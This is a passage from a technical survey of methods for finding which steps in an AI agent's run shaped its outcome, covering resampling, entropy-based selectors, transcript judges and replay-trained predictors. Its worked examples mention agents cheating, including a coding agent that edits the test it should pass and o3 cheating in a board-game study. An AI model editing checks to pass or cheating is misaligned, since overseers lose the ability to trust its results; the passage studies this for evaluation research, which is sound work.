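A control also cancels out the effect of some restore errors. If a missing program makes every continuation fail more often, it lowers both banks' success rates, whereas comparing against the recorded outcome would wrongly attribute the extra failures to the alternative action. The control can't help if only one of the actions needs the missing program. Running the two banks at the same time similarly protects against changes at the provider.

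Control banks can also reveal such defects. Over many runs chosen without regard to their outcome, the average result of the control continuations should match the average recorded result of the original runs. If 60 of 100 original runs succeeded but only 30 percent of the control continuations did, something is missing from the restored state.

The researcher also has to decide whether to execute the original action again or keep its recorded result. Executing it again draws a new result, which is right for judging the action, while keeping the recorded result is right for judging the whole step, including any luck in what the tool returned.

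### Which tasks qualify

Tasks that run entirely inside a closed simulation come closest to being forkable. Zhang replayed one recorded run in four separate ALFWorld installations and got the same checksum each time. Board games against a program also belong in this group, as do simulated businesses such as Canale and Soulis's online shop, if the software restores the whole database.

Coding tasks are suitable for resampling if the tests are stable, the package versions are fixed and the agent leaves no programs running between steps. If it does, the researcher needs snapshots of memory as well as files. Tasks with strict time limits may be unsuitable even then, because a busy server can turn a pass into a failure.

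A researcher can't restore the live web to an earlier step, because pages and search rankings change between the run and the rerun. Tasks that involve real customers, payments or shared company systems can't be restored either. A researcher can build a copy of such a system, but the results then describe the agent's behaviour in the copy, and the agent may act differently if it notices that the system is a copy. In all these cases, a researcher can still redraw a single response. If an agent sends real email, for example, the researcher can draw its next message a hundred times and read every version, as long as the software never sends any of them.

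## Selecting steps by the agent's own uncertainty

A researcher who can restore a run at any step still has to decide where to branch. A rule for choosing the step is called a *selector*. Several recent selectors use the model's own uncertainty because it takes little compute to measure. The software can record token probabilities during the original run if it has access to them. Otherwise, a researcher can estimate uncertainty by redrawing the next response several times, without running any tools.

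The usual measure is *action entropy*,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over every action the agent could take at that step. H is zero if the agent always does the same thing. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5.

### The argument for entropy

Selecting steps by the agent's uncertainty assumes that a step can matter only if the agent could have acted otherwise. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this premise by giving a state with only one available action a criticality of zero. The premise holds for the action but not always for the whole step, because a lucky search result can decide a run even if the agent always types the same search.

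The second premise is that entropy shows whether the agent could have acted otherwise. This is true if the entropy is over actions. From the two premises, people conclude that high-entropy steps are good places to branch.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises imply only that some freedom is necessary for influence. Suppose a coding agent needs to look up a setting, and two files contain identical copies of it. The agent opens each file half the time and solves the task in 60 percent of continuations either way. The entropy is 0.69, but the resampling importance and the alternative contrast are both zero. At another step of the same run, the agent takes a sound approach in 90 percent of draws, which succeeds 65 percent of the time, and a bad approach in the other 10 percent, which succeeds 15 percent of the time. The entropy of this step is 0.33, so a selector that ranks by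 entropy would pick the choice of file first, even though it doesn't affect success.

There is also an argument for the opposite rule, which is to resample steps where the agent's entropy is low. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) trains simulated agents to earn as much reward as possible while acting as randomly as possible. Such an agent learns to act randomly where its choice makes little difference and purposefully where it makes a large one, so low entropy marks the critical states. Language models don't usually learn under that exact objective, but any well-trained agent has some reason to be decisive where mistakes do the most harm. High entropy can mean that the agent doesn't know which option is better or that no option is better, and only experiments can show which is more common.

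Entropy also doesn't depend on which action the agent actually took. It is the average of −log p(a), the *surprisal* of an action, over all the actions the agent might have taken. For the agent that runs the tests before submitting in 95 percent of draws, the entropy is 0.20 whether it ran them this time or skipped them, although skipping them had far larger importance. The surprisal is 0.05 if it ran them and 3.0 if it skipped them. When the aim is to explain one run, a selector should probably use surprisal as well, or it may miss the rare draw that decided the outcome.

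Agents can also be confidently wrong. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, use entropy to train search agents and acknowledge that their method explores no alternatives where the model is sure of a bad action. In one of their examples, a conventionally trained agent has to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. It reads that she married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and answers immediately, when one more search would have found her 1995 marriage to John Leventhal. If this agent answers immediately in nearly every draw, its entropy at that step is close to zero, and the selector skips the step where a different action would have led to the right answer.

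### Entropy over wording

A model can phrase the same action in many ways. Suppose an agent is certain to read a short file called config.py, but it is equally likely to type any of four commands that print the whole file. The entropy over actions is zero. The entropy over the text of the command is 1.39, twice that of an even choice between two different files. In general, when the text determines the action,

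H(text) = H(action) + H(text, given the action)

so entropy over text can never be lower than entropy over actions, and it is higher by the average uncertainty about wording. Steps with a lot of free text, such as search queries, will tend to score high even if every version would return much the same results.

Most estimates also average over tokens, which can cause the opposite error. If a 20-token command contains one even choice between two file names and the other 19 tokens are certain, the average is 0.69/20, or about 0.03. An important one-token choice can therefore score lower than a paragraph of interchangeable phrasing.

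Shen and colleagues sample several actions at a state, divide each action's negative log-probability by its length, and average the results, so their estimate is open to both errors. Li and colleagues reduce the second error by averaging only over the tokens of a tool call that carry meaning. One version of the method in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ignores wording. It samples ten choices and counts how many go to each tool.

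Counting only which tool each sample calls can be too coarse. Opening the test file and opening the faulty code both use the file viewer, so the entropy at step 2 of the four-step run would be zero. Ten samples can also be too few, since an option with a 5 percent chance is absent from all ten about 60 percent of the time. To explain a single run, a researcher can sample the next response 20 or more times and group the samples by what each command would do, but someone then has to judge which commands are equivalent.

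### Critical states in search agents

Shen and colleagues tested directly whether uncertain steps matter more. Their agents answer factual questions by searching and reading a copy of Wikipedia. They define the *criticality* of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent resamples only the action at that state. After the resampled action, the model always takes its most probable token, so later steps add no sampling noise.

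Criticality was estimated for 294 states from 70 questions. At more than half of the states, redrawing the action had almost no effect on the reward. At around 10 percent of them, the standard deviation of the reward across redrawn actions was above 0.4. With a reward of 0 or 1, that means between 20 and 80 percent of the redrawn actions led to success.

Always taking the most probable token after an action removes sampling noise, but it measures whether a single path succeeds instead of how often ordinary continuations succeed. If 55 percent of ordinary continuations succeed after one action and 45 percent after another, the single path might well succeed for the first and fail for the second, making a small difference look decisive. If the success rates are 60 and 95 percent, both paths might succeed, and the difference would disappear.

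States with high criticality had higher entropy, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42 (p = 0.002). Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one, minus the probability of the reverse. Ignoring ties, 0.42 means that the critical state has higher entropy in 71 percent of pairs.

Selecting states by entropy would be useful but far from reliable. Suppose one state in ten is critical and entropy follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. If a researcher picks the tenth of states with the highest entropy, about 27 percent of the picks will be critical, compared with 10 percent for random picks. Nearly three quarters of the branches would still go to uncritical states, and the same share of critical states would get no branch.

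The p-value probably overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test assumes independent observations and the 294 states come from only 70 runs. It is also unclear how much of the separation is due to uncertainty itself. Shen and colleagues found that states before a search or a page visit were more critical than those before reading or answering, and that the first few states of a run were more critical than later ones. If search queries also have higher entropy, perhaps because there are many ways to phrase them, a rule that picks early searches might do nearly as well without using any probabilities. Shen and colleagues note that neither the type of action nor its position fully determines criticality, but they don't report the effect of entropy among actions of the same type.

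Their training method uses entropy to choose where to branch a tree of runs. It starts with a few complete runs of a question, then repeatedly forks the state with the highest H/n, where H is the state's entropy and n is the number of actions already sampled there. For example, it forks a state with entropy 0.4 and one sampled action (H/n = 0.40) before a state with entropy 0.9 and three sampled actions (H/n = 0.30). Each action's credit is the estimated reward after it minus the estimated reward before it, the same difference as in resampling importance. Training uses only the states where the method sampled more than one action.

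With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model limited to ten actions, the method reached an average F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) of 58.4. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that gives every step in a run the same credit, reached 57.0. The two used similar amounts of computing, 404 and 423 GPU-hours respectively.

Replacing entropy with a random choice of where to fork lowered the score to 56.2, below that of ordinary training. The random version also sampled more actions per question, 91 against 82, so a smaller budget can't explain the drop. This is good evidence that entropy helps this kind of training, though the strength of the evidence depends on how much results vary between training runs. Shen and colleagues tested the lead over GRPO by repeating the evaluation with four random seeds, which measures variation in the evaluation but not between training runs.

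### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Li and colleagues combine entropy with the type of action. Their selector gives step t the score

score(t) = H_t (1 + λ · type(a_t))

with λ = 0.6. H_t is the average entropy over the meaningful tokens of the tool call, counting only tokens that the required format allows. The type values favour actions that change something.

| Action | Type value | Entropy is multiplied by |
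|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 0 | 1.00 |
| Running selected tests | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Shell command, including searches | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Editing a file | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The selector skips submissions and every step with an entropy of 0.4 or less. It then takes the four highest-scoring steps that remain, or all of them if there are fewer than four.

Suppose that in the four-step run, the entropy is 0.3 when the agent lists the files, 0.9 when it opens the test file and 0.7 when it edits the test. Listing the files fails the gate. Opening the test file scores 0.90 and editing the test scores 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. With four branches available, the selector uses both steps. With only one branch, it would choose editing the test (importance 0.15) over opening the test file (importance 0.60).

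The gate probably favours longer free text even before the type values apply. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two file names contributes 0.69 in total, so if nothing else in the call is uncertain, the average passes 0.4 only when the call has a single meaningful token. An edit with many moderately uncertain tokens can pass more easily. Reads sometimes pass too. In the numerical bug case, the selector chose the turn where the agent read the test file.

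At each selected step, the agent takes one different action and finishes the task from there. The original action's credit is the original run's final score minus the new run's. Hidden tests score each run as 0 or 1, so this credit can be 1, 0 or −1. In one failed run, the agent fixed a validation bug but made a typo in an error message that a hidden test checked. The new run made a slightly different edit with the right message and passed, so the original edit received −1. Steps that the selector didn't choose get the ordinary credit, which is the run's score minus the average score of eight runs on the same task.

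If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with either of the two identical files, the original run and the branch will have different scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of the time. Almost half of such branches would therefore reward or penalise a choice that made no difference. These rewards and penalties cancel out only over many runs.

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 runs with their method and with GRPO, then tested both on SWE-Bench-Verified.

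| Comparison | GRPO | Counterfactual Rollout Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of runs | 36.4% (188 H100-hours) | 41.7% (321 H100-hours) |
| Same time on the same hardware | 36.7% (321 H100-hours) | 41.7% (321 H100-hours) |

The first comparison is unequal because the branches took 133 hours of GPU time that GRPO didn't use. In the second, GRPO used the extra time to complete 37,824 runs, but its score rose by only 0.3 points. Extra computing therefore doesn't explain the five-point lead. The results are averages over three training runs, and the variation between them was well under a point for Li and colleagues' method.

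The gain doesn't seem to depend on branches that look bad because their first action is invalid. In a log of 20,000 branches, 12 percent began with an invalid action. Filtering out such branches changed the score from 36.2 to 36.4 percent in a smaller experiment with one training run per version.

### How Li and colleagues compare selectors

Li and colleagues also used 2,000 training runs to check how often the step their selector chose was the agent's first contact with a file that the reference solution changes. In a separate set of 300 runs, they sampled four alternatives at each selected step and measured the absolute value of the resulting credit.

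| Selector | First contact with a relevant file | Credit among the largest tenth | Average size of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Evenly spaced | 15% | 11% | 0.11 |
| Entropy only | 30% | 24% | 0.18 |
| Entropy and action type | 41% | 28% | 0.21 |

Selecting steps by entropy alone more than doubles the share of large credits, to 24 percent, which is close to the 27 percent that Cliff's delta implies for search agents. Evenly spaced steps do no better than random ones. In the ablation, the random and evenly spaced selectors choose only among steps that passed the entropy gate, so it compares ways of ranking those steps but doesn't test whether the gate excludes the right ones.

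The rise from 30 to 41 percent in the first column is weak evidence for the action types, because the type values favour edits, and an edit is an obvious way for an agent to touch a file that needs changing. The other two columns avoid this problem, but a large value in them can mean that the outcome was still open, whatever the agent did at that step. If the alternatives at a step make no difference and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, the average size of the credit is 0.48, more than twice the highest average in the table. Averaging four branches reduces the noise in each credit but doesn't change the 0.48 average, because the original run still contributes a single 0 or 1.

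Li and colleagues describe all three columns as proxies that can't establish the causal role of a single step. They also compared selectors by how well the trained agent performed, and using entropy and action type together did better than using either alone.

### Repairing failed tool use

Wei and colleagues use entropy to decide which step to retry after a failed run, in a simulated online shop with 1,000 tools. Each task comes with a fixed plan, and at each step the agent chooses a tool or decides that it needs none. The model samples ten choices at each step, and the software executes the most common one. If the final result is wrong, the software returns to the step with the highest entropy, tries another tool from the ten samples and continues from there. If that fails too, it tries other uncertain choices, up to five attempts in total, including the first.

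With Claude Sonnet 4, the method completed 54.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 29.3 percent for a single ordinary attempt and 44.7 percent for Reflexion, in which the model reflects on each failure before trying again. Nearly all of the gain came from the branches. The first attempt alone, with its ten votes per step, succeeded about 32 percent of the time, while a budget of ten attempts raised the rate to about 60 percent. The method depends on detecting failed runs, which the simulator does by checking the result against a reference answer.

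How much of the gain is due to entropy is less clear, because four extra attempts with different tools would save some runs wherever the branches started, and none of the methods in the comparison branches from random steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose probabilities Wei and colleagues could read directly, provides some indirect evidence. It completed 67.8 percent of the tasks when entropy was calculated from those probabilities, and 51.3 percent when it was estimated from ten samples. Better estimates of uncertainty seem to help, although the probabilities may also have supplied alternatives that the ten samples missed.

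In the same experiment, the model was often confidently wrong. Wei and colleagues counted a step as an error if the agent's first choice of tool differed from the reference solution. The error rate rose with entropy, from 51 percent in the lowest of five bands to 94 percent in the top two combined. But the lowest band, which the method would try last, held 365 of the 584 steps and more than half of the errors (184 of 349).

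An error by this definition may not affect the outcome, since several tools can do the same job. Qwen's choices matched the reference at only 36.4 percent of the steps that needed a tool, yet it reached the right final result in about two thirds of the tasks. Many of the mismatches were probably harmless, so the rising error rate does not measure a rise in the steps' influence on the outcome.

A repair tool that can propose its own alternatives shouldn't exclude steps with low entropy, because a confident mistake may be the easiest to fix. Excluding them makes more sense when explaining a run with on-policy draws, since an action the agent almost always takes has little resampling importance if the environment always responds the same way.

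### What a training gain can show

If an agent improves after training on branches from the selected steps, those branches provided a useful training signal on average. But the selected steps aren't necessarily the ones that determined the outcomes of the original runs.

One reason to select uncertain steps is that they are easier to train. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the update to the score of the chosen action is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that action. Given the same credit, the update is ten times as large for an action with a probability of 0.5 as for one with a probability of 0.95. Selecting uncertain steps therefore directs the branches to steps where the model can learn quickly, even if there are equally influential steps where it already strongly favors one action.

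The gain also depends on how training uses the branches. Li and colleagues compared two methods with the same selector, the same number of branches per run and the same 48 H100-hours. The first replaced the original run with a branch whenever the branch scored higher, and reached 34.4 percent. The second kept the original run and used the difference in scores as credit, and reached 36.2 percent. Ordinary training reached 33.3 percent, so the same selector gave a gain of 1.1 points with the first method and 2.9 with the second. The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how well the selector found influential steps.

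Shen and colleagues also found that their agent, trained with most actions left out of the update, kept a wider range of behaviour than one trained with GRPO. They credit this variety for the agent's better results on unfamiliar benchmarks. Leaving many actions out might preserve some variety even if the selector chose the wrong ones.

Their comparison with random forking is more informative because it changes only how the method chooses where to fork. But it measures how useful the chosen steps are for training. To find out whether those steps influenced the outcome more than random steps did, a researcher has to draw banks at both kinds of step in the same runs and compare the effects. Zhang made a related comparison for repairs in a household simulation. Branches from positions where model confidence was lowest succeeded 3.33 percentage points more often than branches from random positions,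 but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

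## Selecting steps from the recorded transcript

Selection based on entropy uses how freely the agent chose at a step, but not what happened next. The finished transcript also contains the later steps and the outcome, so a reader can look for the place where the run went wrong. A researcher can give this job to a language model, usually called a *judge*, or train a smaller statistical model to predict which steps would show a large effect if rerun. Both take far less compute than rerunning the agent from every step.

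### How often judges find the annotated error

The usual test gives a judge a failed run and compares the step it names with the step that people marked as the decisive error. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) puts the accuracy of the benchmark's original judges at no more than 14 percent. That is hardly better than random guessing, which by the paper's figures is right 13.5 percent of the time on the 126 shorter runs, which average 8.7 steps, and 5.2 percent on the 58 longer ones, or about 11 percent overall.

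Judges have since improved on Who&When but still do badly on long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five benchmarks of coding, web use, travel planning and other tasks. Twenty-two computer science students read the runs and marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4 percent of the runs more than 100 steps followed it.

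In one of the runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they were totals for two nights. The agent later checked the plan several times and corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget, but the hotel total stayed wrong. To find the error, a judge has to trace the final budget back through those checks to the step where the agent first recorded the prices.

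Zhang and colleagues tested six methods of judging with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Names the marked step | Within five steps of it |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT (traces dependencies between steps) | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeatedly halve the run | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Read one step at a time | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Read the whole run at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| ECHO (several analyses vote) | 13.2% | 24.7% |
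| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% |

RCTA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to list suspicious steps, and rereads the original text of those steps. If one agent was following another's instruction, RCTA also retrieves the instruction so the judge can check whether the error was already in it.

Using a stronger model helped less with RCTA than when the model read the whole run at once. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the marked step 17.0 percent of the time when it read the whole run at once, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found it 7.5 percent of the time. With RCTA, they scored 30.0 and 27.0 percent, and Kimi K3 had the best result at 31.5 percent. The standard error on 200 runs is about 3 points, so the three RCTA results are hard to tell apart.

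The first five methods in the table scored between 30.4 and 36.4 percent on Who&When with the same model. Longer runs may explain the drop, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how the agents work together. Within *LongRCA Bench*, every method did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as the runs got longer.

The labels themselves are uncertain, so some of the judges' answers that were marked wrong are probably defensible. Where more than one student annotated a run, only 40.3 percent of pairs agreed on the exact step, and 38.1 percent were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 runs, some of them because the answer remained ambiguous.

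RCTA's answer can help a researcher choose where to branch even when it is a few steps off. The marked step is within five steps of the answer in 37.4 percent of runs, whereas a random stretch of eleven consecutive steps in a 156-step run would contain it about 7 percent of the time. The researcher could draw one bank at each end of the eleven steps around the answer, and sample between them only if the outcome rate differs. In nearly two thirds of runs, however, the marked step is outside that stretch.

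### The marked error may have little influence

These scores measure agreement with annotators who worked from transcripts. A judge that always found the annotated error could still be poor at identifying influential steps.

Suppose the travel agent misreads the hotel price in 95 percent of draws and fails whenever it does. The annotator is right to mark the step, and an engineer who wants to fix the agent should start there. But a researcher who resamples the step 20 times will probably find no effect, because nearly every redraw repeats the mistake.

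A step can also be influential without containing an error for an annotator to mark. In the board-game study, the action that most increased o3's cheating was a failed attempt to read some source code, which was harmless in itself. Successful runs also have influential steps, and a judge looking for mistakes would have no reason to select them.

The benchmarks label different steps. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Who&When and LongRCA Bench both mark the earliest decisive error, while TraceElephant marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Failure as a Process, a collection of 1,184 coding runs, gives each run separate labels for the decisive error, the point after which the agent in practice doesn't recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. The label for inevitable failure is the closest to a commitment point, so a judge trained to find it would tend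 to choose later steps to branch from than a judge trained on decisive errors.

### Hindsight

A judge that reads a whole run knows how it ended, which can distort its view of the earlier steps. He and colleagues explain this as *collider bias*. A collider is an event with two or more causes, and learning that it happened makes those causes look connected even if they are independent. Suppose a coding agent could edit the wrong file either because an early search misled it or because the bug report was vague. A judge that sees the wrong edit and notices the vague report may excuse the search, even though a vague report is no evidence about whether the search misled the agent.

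There is also a simpler reason to expect a judge to pick late steps. In the four-step run, the cheating rate is 95 percent once the agent has edited the test, and it is nearly the same whichever file the agent opened beforehand. A judge looking for the step that best accounts for the outcome will therefore choose the edit, even though opening the test file had four times the importance.

He and colleagues tested whether seeing later steps changes which step a model judge chooses. They used 70 runs in which a coding agent looked for the files that a bug fix would have to change. The same model judged each run twice with the same instructions, once with the steps after the one it was scoring visible and once with them hidden. When it could see them, it chose a later step in 59 runs, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. The average shift was 54 percent of the length of the run, or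 about eleven steps in a run of 20. Two other judges, tested with the first on 23 of the runs, showed average shifts of 39 and 43 percent.

This is strong evidence that seeing the later steps shifts a judge's choices towards the end of a run, at least on this task. It doesn't show which of the two verdicts is more accurate. He and colleagues had no reliable measurements of influence to compare them with, since none of their 190 replayed effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Later steps also contain information that a judge may need. If an agent makes an error at step 3 and repairs it at step 6, a judge that sees only the first three steps can't take the repair into account when it assesses the error's lasting harm.

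On *LongRCA Bench*, judges' accuracy did not consistently fall as errors lay further from the end of the run. This suggests that a judge with the whole transcript can sometimes find an early error, despite the pull towards the end. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison concerns annotated errors and the runs differ in other ways.

He and colleagues also examined which kinds of steps the judge picked. When it was shown everything, 90 percent of its choices were steps that opened or revealed one of the files the fix had to change, compared with 41 percent of all steps. Among these steps, it tended to pick later ones. A rule that always picks the last such step, without using a language model, chose the same step as the judge in 24 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for a random step. The judge seems to have picked steps that were visibly relevant to the answer. One of the two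 other judges showed no clear preference for these steps, so the kind of step a judge picks varies more between models than the tendency to pick steps near the end.

### Judges that choose where to branch

A researcher can also skip the error label and ask a judge where a change would make the most difference. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) does this to find failures in customer-service agents. A second model plays the customer, and the software saves the whole state of the conversation before each customer message.

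After a conversation ends, a judge called the *junction chooser* reads the full transcript, including the tool calls. It is instructed to name the customer message that would have changed the agent's behaviour most if the customer had put it differently while still wanting the same thing. A model then writes three alternative messages, and the software picks the one whose meaning is furthest from the original. The conversation resumes from the saved state with the new message.

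In one example, a customer asks an airline to cancel a booking but can't prove that it is insured. The agent refuses to cancel and escalates the case, as the rules require. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancels the booking even though the airline's record shows no insurance, a failure that did not occur in the original conversation.

Nakash and colleagues compared versions of the method on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with twelve conversations per task in each version.

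| Version | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 resumed at the chosen message | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a new customer message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Choosing the junction led to more failures per token, but in fewer tasks. Most of the rise from 13.6 to 15.1 could come from branches not repeating the start of the conversation. On the airline tasks, a branch used about 20 percent fewer agent tokens than a full conversation. If the saving was similar elsewhere, replacing four of the twelve conversations with branches would raise the figure to about 14.5 even if branches failed no more often than full conversations.

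Nakash and colleagues say that branching at the messages the judge chooses changes behaviour more than branching at fixed positions, but the comparison of versions doesn't include branches from fixed or random messages. It is therefore stronger evidence for branching in general, and for rewriting the customer's message in particular, than for letting the judge choose where to branch. The method changes what the customer says and leaves the agent free to respond, so it tests how sensitive the agent is to its user, not the influence of any action the agent took.

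To get an agent to use newly added tools, *ToolAnchor* applies a judge to the agent's own decisions. The judge, a stronger model, reads the whole failed run and picks one round of reasoning, tool use and result. It is prompted to prefer rounds that affect many later steps, where a different decision could change the run's direction and probably improve the outcome. It is also prompted to favour strategic decisions, such as which tool to use or how to interpret evidence.

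The stronger model uses the full transcript to choose the round, but sees only what came before that round when it writes the replacement. Otherwise, the replacement could include information that the agent had not yet found. Most of the chosen rounds fall within the first 10 to 20, so a judge with the full transcript doesn't necessarily favour late rounds if its instructions emphasise later consequences.

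In a preliminary test on 100 failed runs from each of two datasets, the agent resumed either from its original context or from a version of it with one round replaced.

| Context the agent resumed from | Success on text search | Success on image search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 11% |
| Round replaced by GPT-5 | 6% | 17% |
| Round replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 23% |

The largest gain, 12 points on image search, is a little over two standard errors, assuming the groups are independent, while the gains on text search could be due to chance. The test also changes both the place and the content of the decision, so it can't show how much the choice of round contributed. *ToolAnchor* examines that choice in a separate comparison, using 200 runs from each of two datasets, and reports that rounds chosen by its criteria led to more recoveries than random rounds, the first mistaken round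 or the last mistaken round.

### Testing the judge's guess by replay

Since judges are often wrong, several methods treat their answers as guesses to check. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, describes an attribution as a hypothesis to test. The judge narrows the candidates, and reruns show whether changing the chosen step changes the result.

*ToolAnchor* checks its replacements in this way before training on them. The agent gets three attempts from each edited context, and the context passes if at least one succeeds. Another judge then decides whether the replacement contributed to the success. About 33.7 percent of the contexts passed the first check, and 32.0 percent passed both.

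The first check is lenient because it allows three attempts. If every failed run had the success rates measured from the original contexts, 4 and 11 percent, then three attempts without replacing anything would succeed at least once in about 12 and 30 percent of cases. The true figures would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few easy tasks. Still, a fair share of the contexts that passed may have done so only because of the extra attempts, and the second judge rejected only about one in twenty of the contexts that passed.

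*CausalFlow* (2026) tests every step of a failed run. For each step, a model writes K corrections that change the original as little as possible. The software inserts each correction and re-executes everything after it. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

CRS(step) = 1 if at least one of the K reruns succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

The score has the same weakness. Suppose K is 3 and the agent succeeds in 20 percent of reruns regardless of the correction. Each step then scores 1 with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, so in a run of 20 steps about ten would seem responsible for the failure even though none of the corrections helped. Rerunning the original action as many times, as Canale and Soulis do for their repairs, would show that the corrections made no difference. Using the share of successful reruns instead of the maximum would also distinguish a correction that always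 works from one that worked once.

Testing every step also loses most of the reduction in reruns that a judge could offer. With three corrections per step, a run of 156 steps needs 468 reruns. A judge could instead shortlist a few steps, so that only those need reruns.

*REFLECT* (2026), by Lin, Wang and colleagues, looks for the faulty step in *silent failures*, in which no obvious error message marks the problem. A judge first names a suspected step and explains what is wrong with it. The software then applies a correction written for that diagnosis and replays the run under controlled conditions. If the outcome changes, the judge compares the original and corrected runs and makes its final choice of step. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same judging model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool use.

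Comparing the two runs gives the judge evidence that the original transcript lacks. But like any repair, a successful correction shows only that the run could still be fixed at that step, which may come long after the original error. A judge that treats the correction as proof that the error began there would again pick a step too late in the run.

### Predictors trained on earlier replays

Reruns can also supply data for training a model to recognise important steps in new transcripts without rerunning them. *AgenTracer* (2025) built a dataset of more than 2,000 failed runs. For some, it replaced the agents' actions with correct guidance and replayed the run to find the decisive error. For others, it inserted a fault at a known step. It then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the decisive step.

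Cha and colleagues compare this model with others on Who&When, including a small statistical model of their own. Their model ranks steps without using a language model, based on simple features such as position, length, amount of new wording, and signs of an error or of disagreement between agents.

| Method | 126 shorter runs | 58 longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
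| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer's trained model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Cha and colleagues' model | 36.5% | 24.1% |

On the longer runs, always picking the longest step did as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Cha and colleagues' model scored highest there, but it got only 14 answers right to AgenTracer's 12. It was also trained on other runs from the same benchmark, which may have taught it where the annotators' labels tend to fall, whereas AgenTracer's model was trained on runs from outside the benchmark. The table is better evidence that every method struggled to find errors in long transcripts than that any one method is best.

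### BranchPoint-Latent

Cha and colleagues' main system, BranchPoint-Latent, predicts the effects of replay rather than predicting human labels. It first turns a transcript into a graph. Each event, such as a message, a tool call, a decision or a write to memory, becomes a point, and links show which events passed information to which others. Each point also stores details such as the tool involved, signs of uncertainty and, where available, data from inside the model.

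The system calculates 13 features for each event from this graph. One is *centrality*, which measures how well connected the event is. Others capture whether much of the traffic between agents passes through the event, whether the agents disagree, how long information stays in memory, how new the content is, how uncertain the model seems, and how its internal state changes. Calculating them takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

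To label the training data, the software removed an event, replayed the rest of the run and measured the event's effect, which combines changes in the outcome, the system's state and the course of the run. The data cover 163,815 events in 37 families of runs. Each family contains runs of one type, mostly made from the same dataset.

Cha and colleagues first trained a linear scorer, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds the results. Fixed weights are limiting because the useful features differ between kinds of run. Centrality works well where many events feed into a few others but misses a decisive tool call with few links. Their second model therefore uses 400 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. A tree can combine conditions, for example by relying on centrality except at tool calls. The trees learn to rank a run's events by effect, because a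 selector needs only the ranking. The final selection also penalises events that resemble one another.

The main test is how many of a run's high-effect events appear among a selector's top five. Cha and colleagues report two evaluations. In the second, they tested the ranking model on families absent from its training data.

| Selector | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Last five events | 0.29 | – |
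| Five random events | 0.45 | – |
| Centrality | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Linear scorer | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ranking model, unseen families | – | 0.93 |

The ranking model's lead is large, but the fair comparison is with the 0.74 that centrality scored in the same evaluation, where the linear scorer did no better than centrality. Much of the ranking model's gain came from families where fixed weights failed badly. On runs made from programming problems, the linear scorer found none of the high-effect events and the ranking model found all of them.

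Random selection scored 0.45, as one would expect when choosing five events from about eleven. This task is therefore much easier than selecting steps from a long agent run, where five random steps out of 156 would contain about 3 percent of the top five. Choosing the last five events scored poorly, so a judge that favored the end of these runs would have done worse than chance.

The labels differ from resampling importance because removing an event measures how much the rest of the run depended on it, whether or not the agent could have acted otherwise. For example, deleting the travel agent's record of the hotel price would disrupt the plan even if the price had been correct. Removing a well-connected event will often have a large effect because many later events use it, which probably explains part of centrality's success.

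This difference may also explain why uncertainty, which did fairly well at finding critical states in search agents, did badly here. Used alone, it was negatively correlated with the removal effect. An agent is often certain about the information that everything else depends on, such as the text of the question. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that correcting or rerouting an event instead of removing it would change the labels and require recalibrating the predictor.

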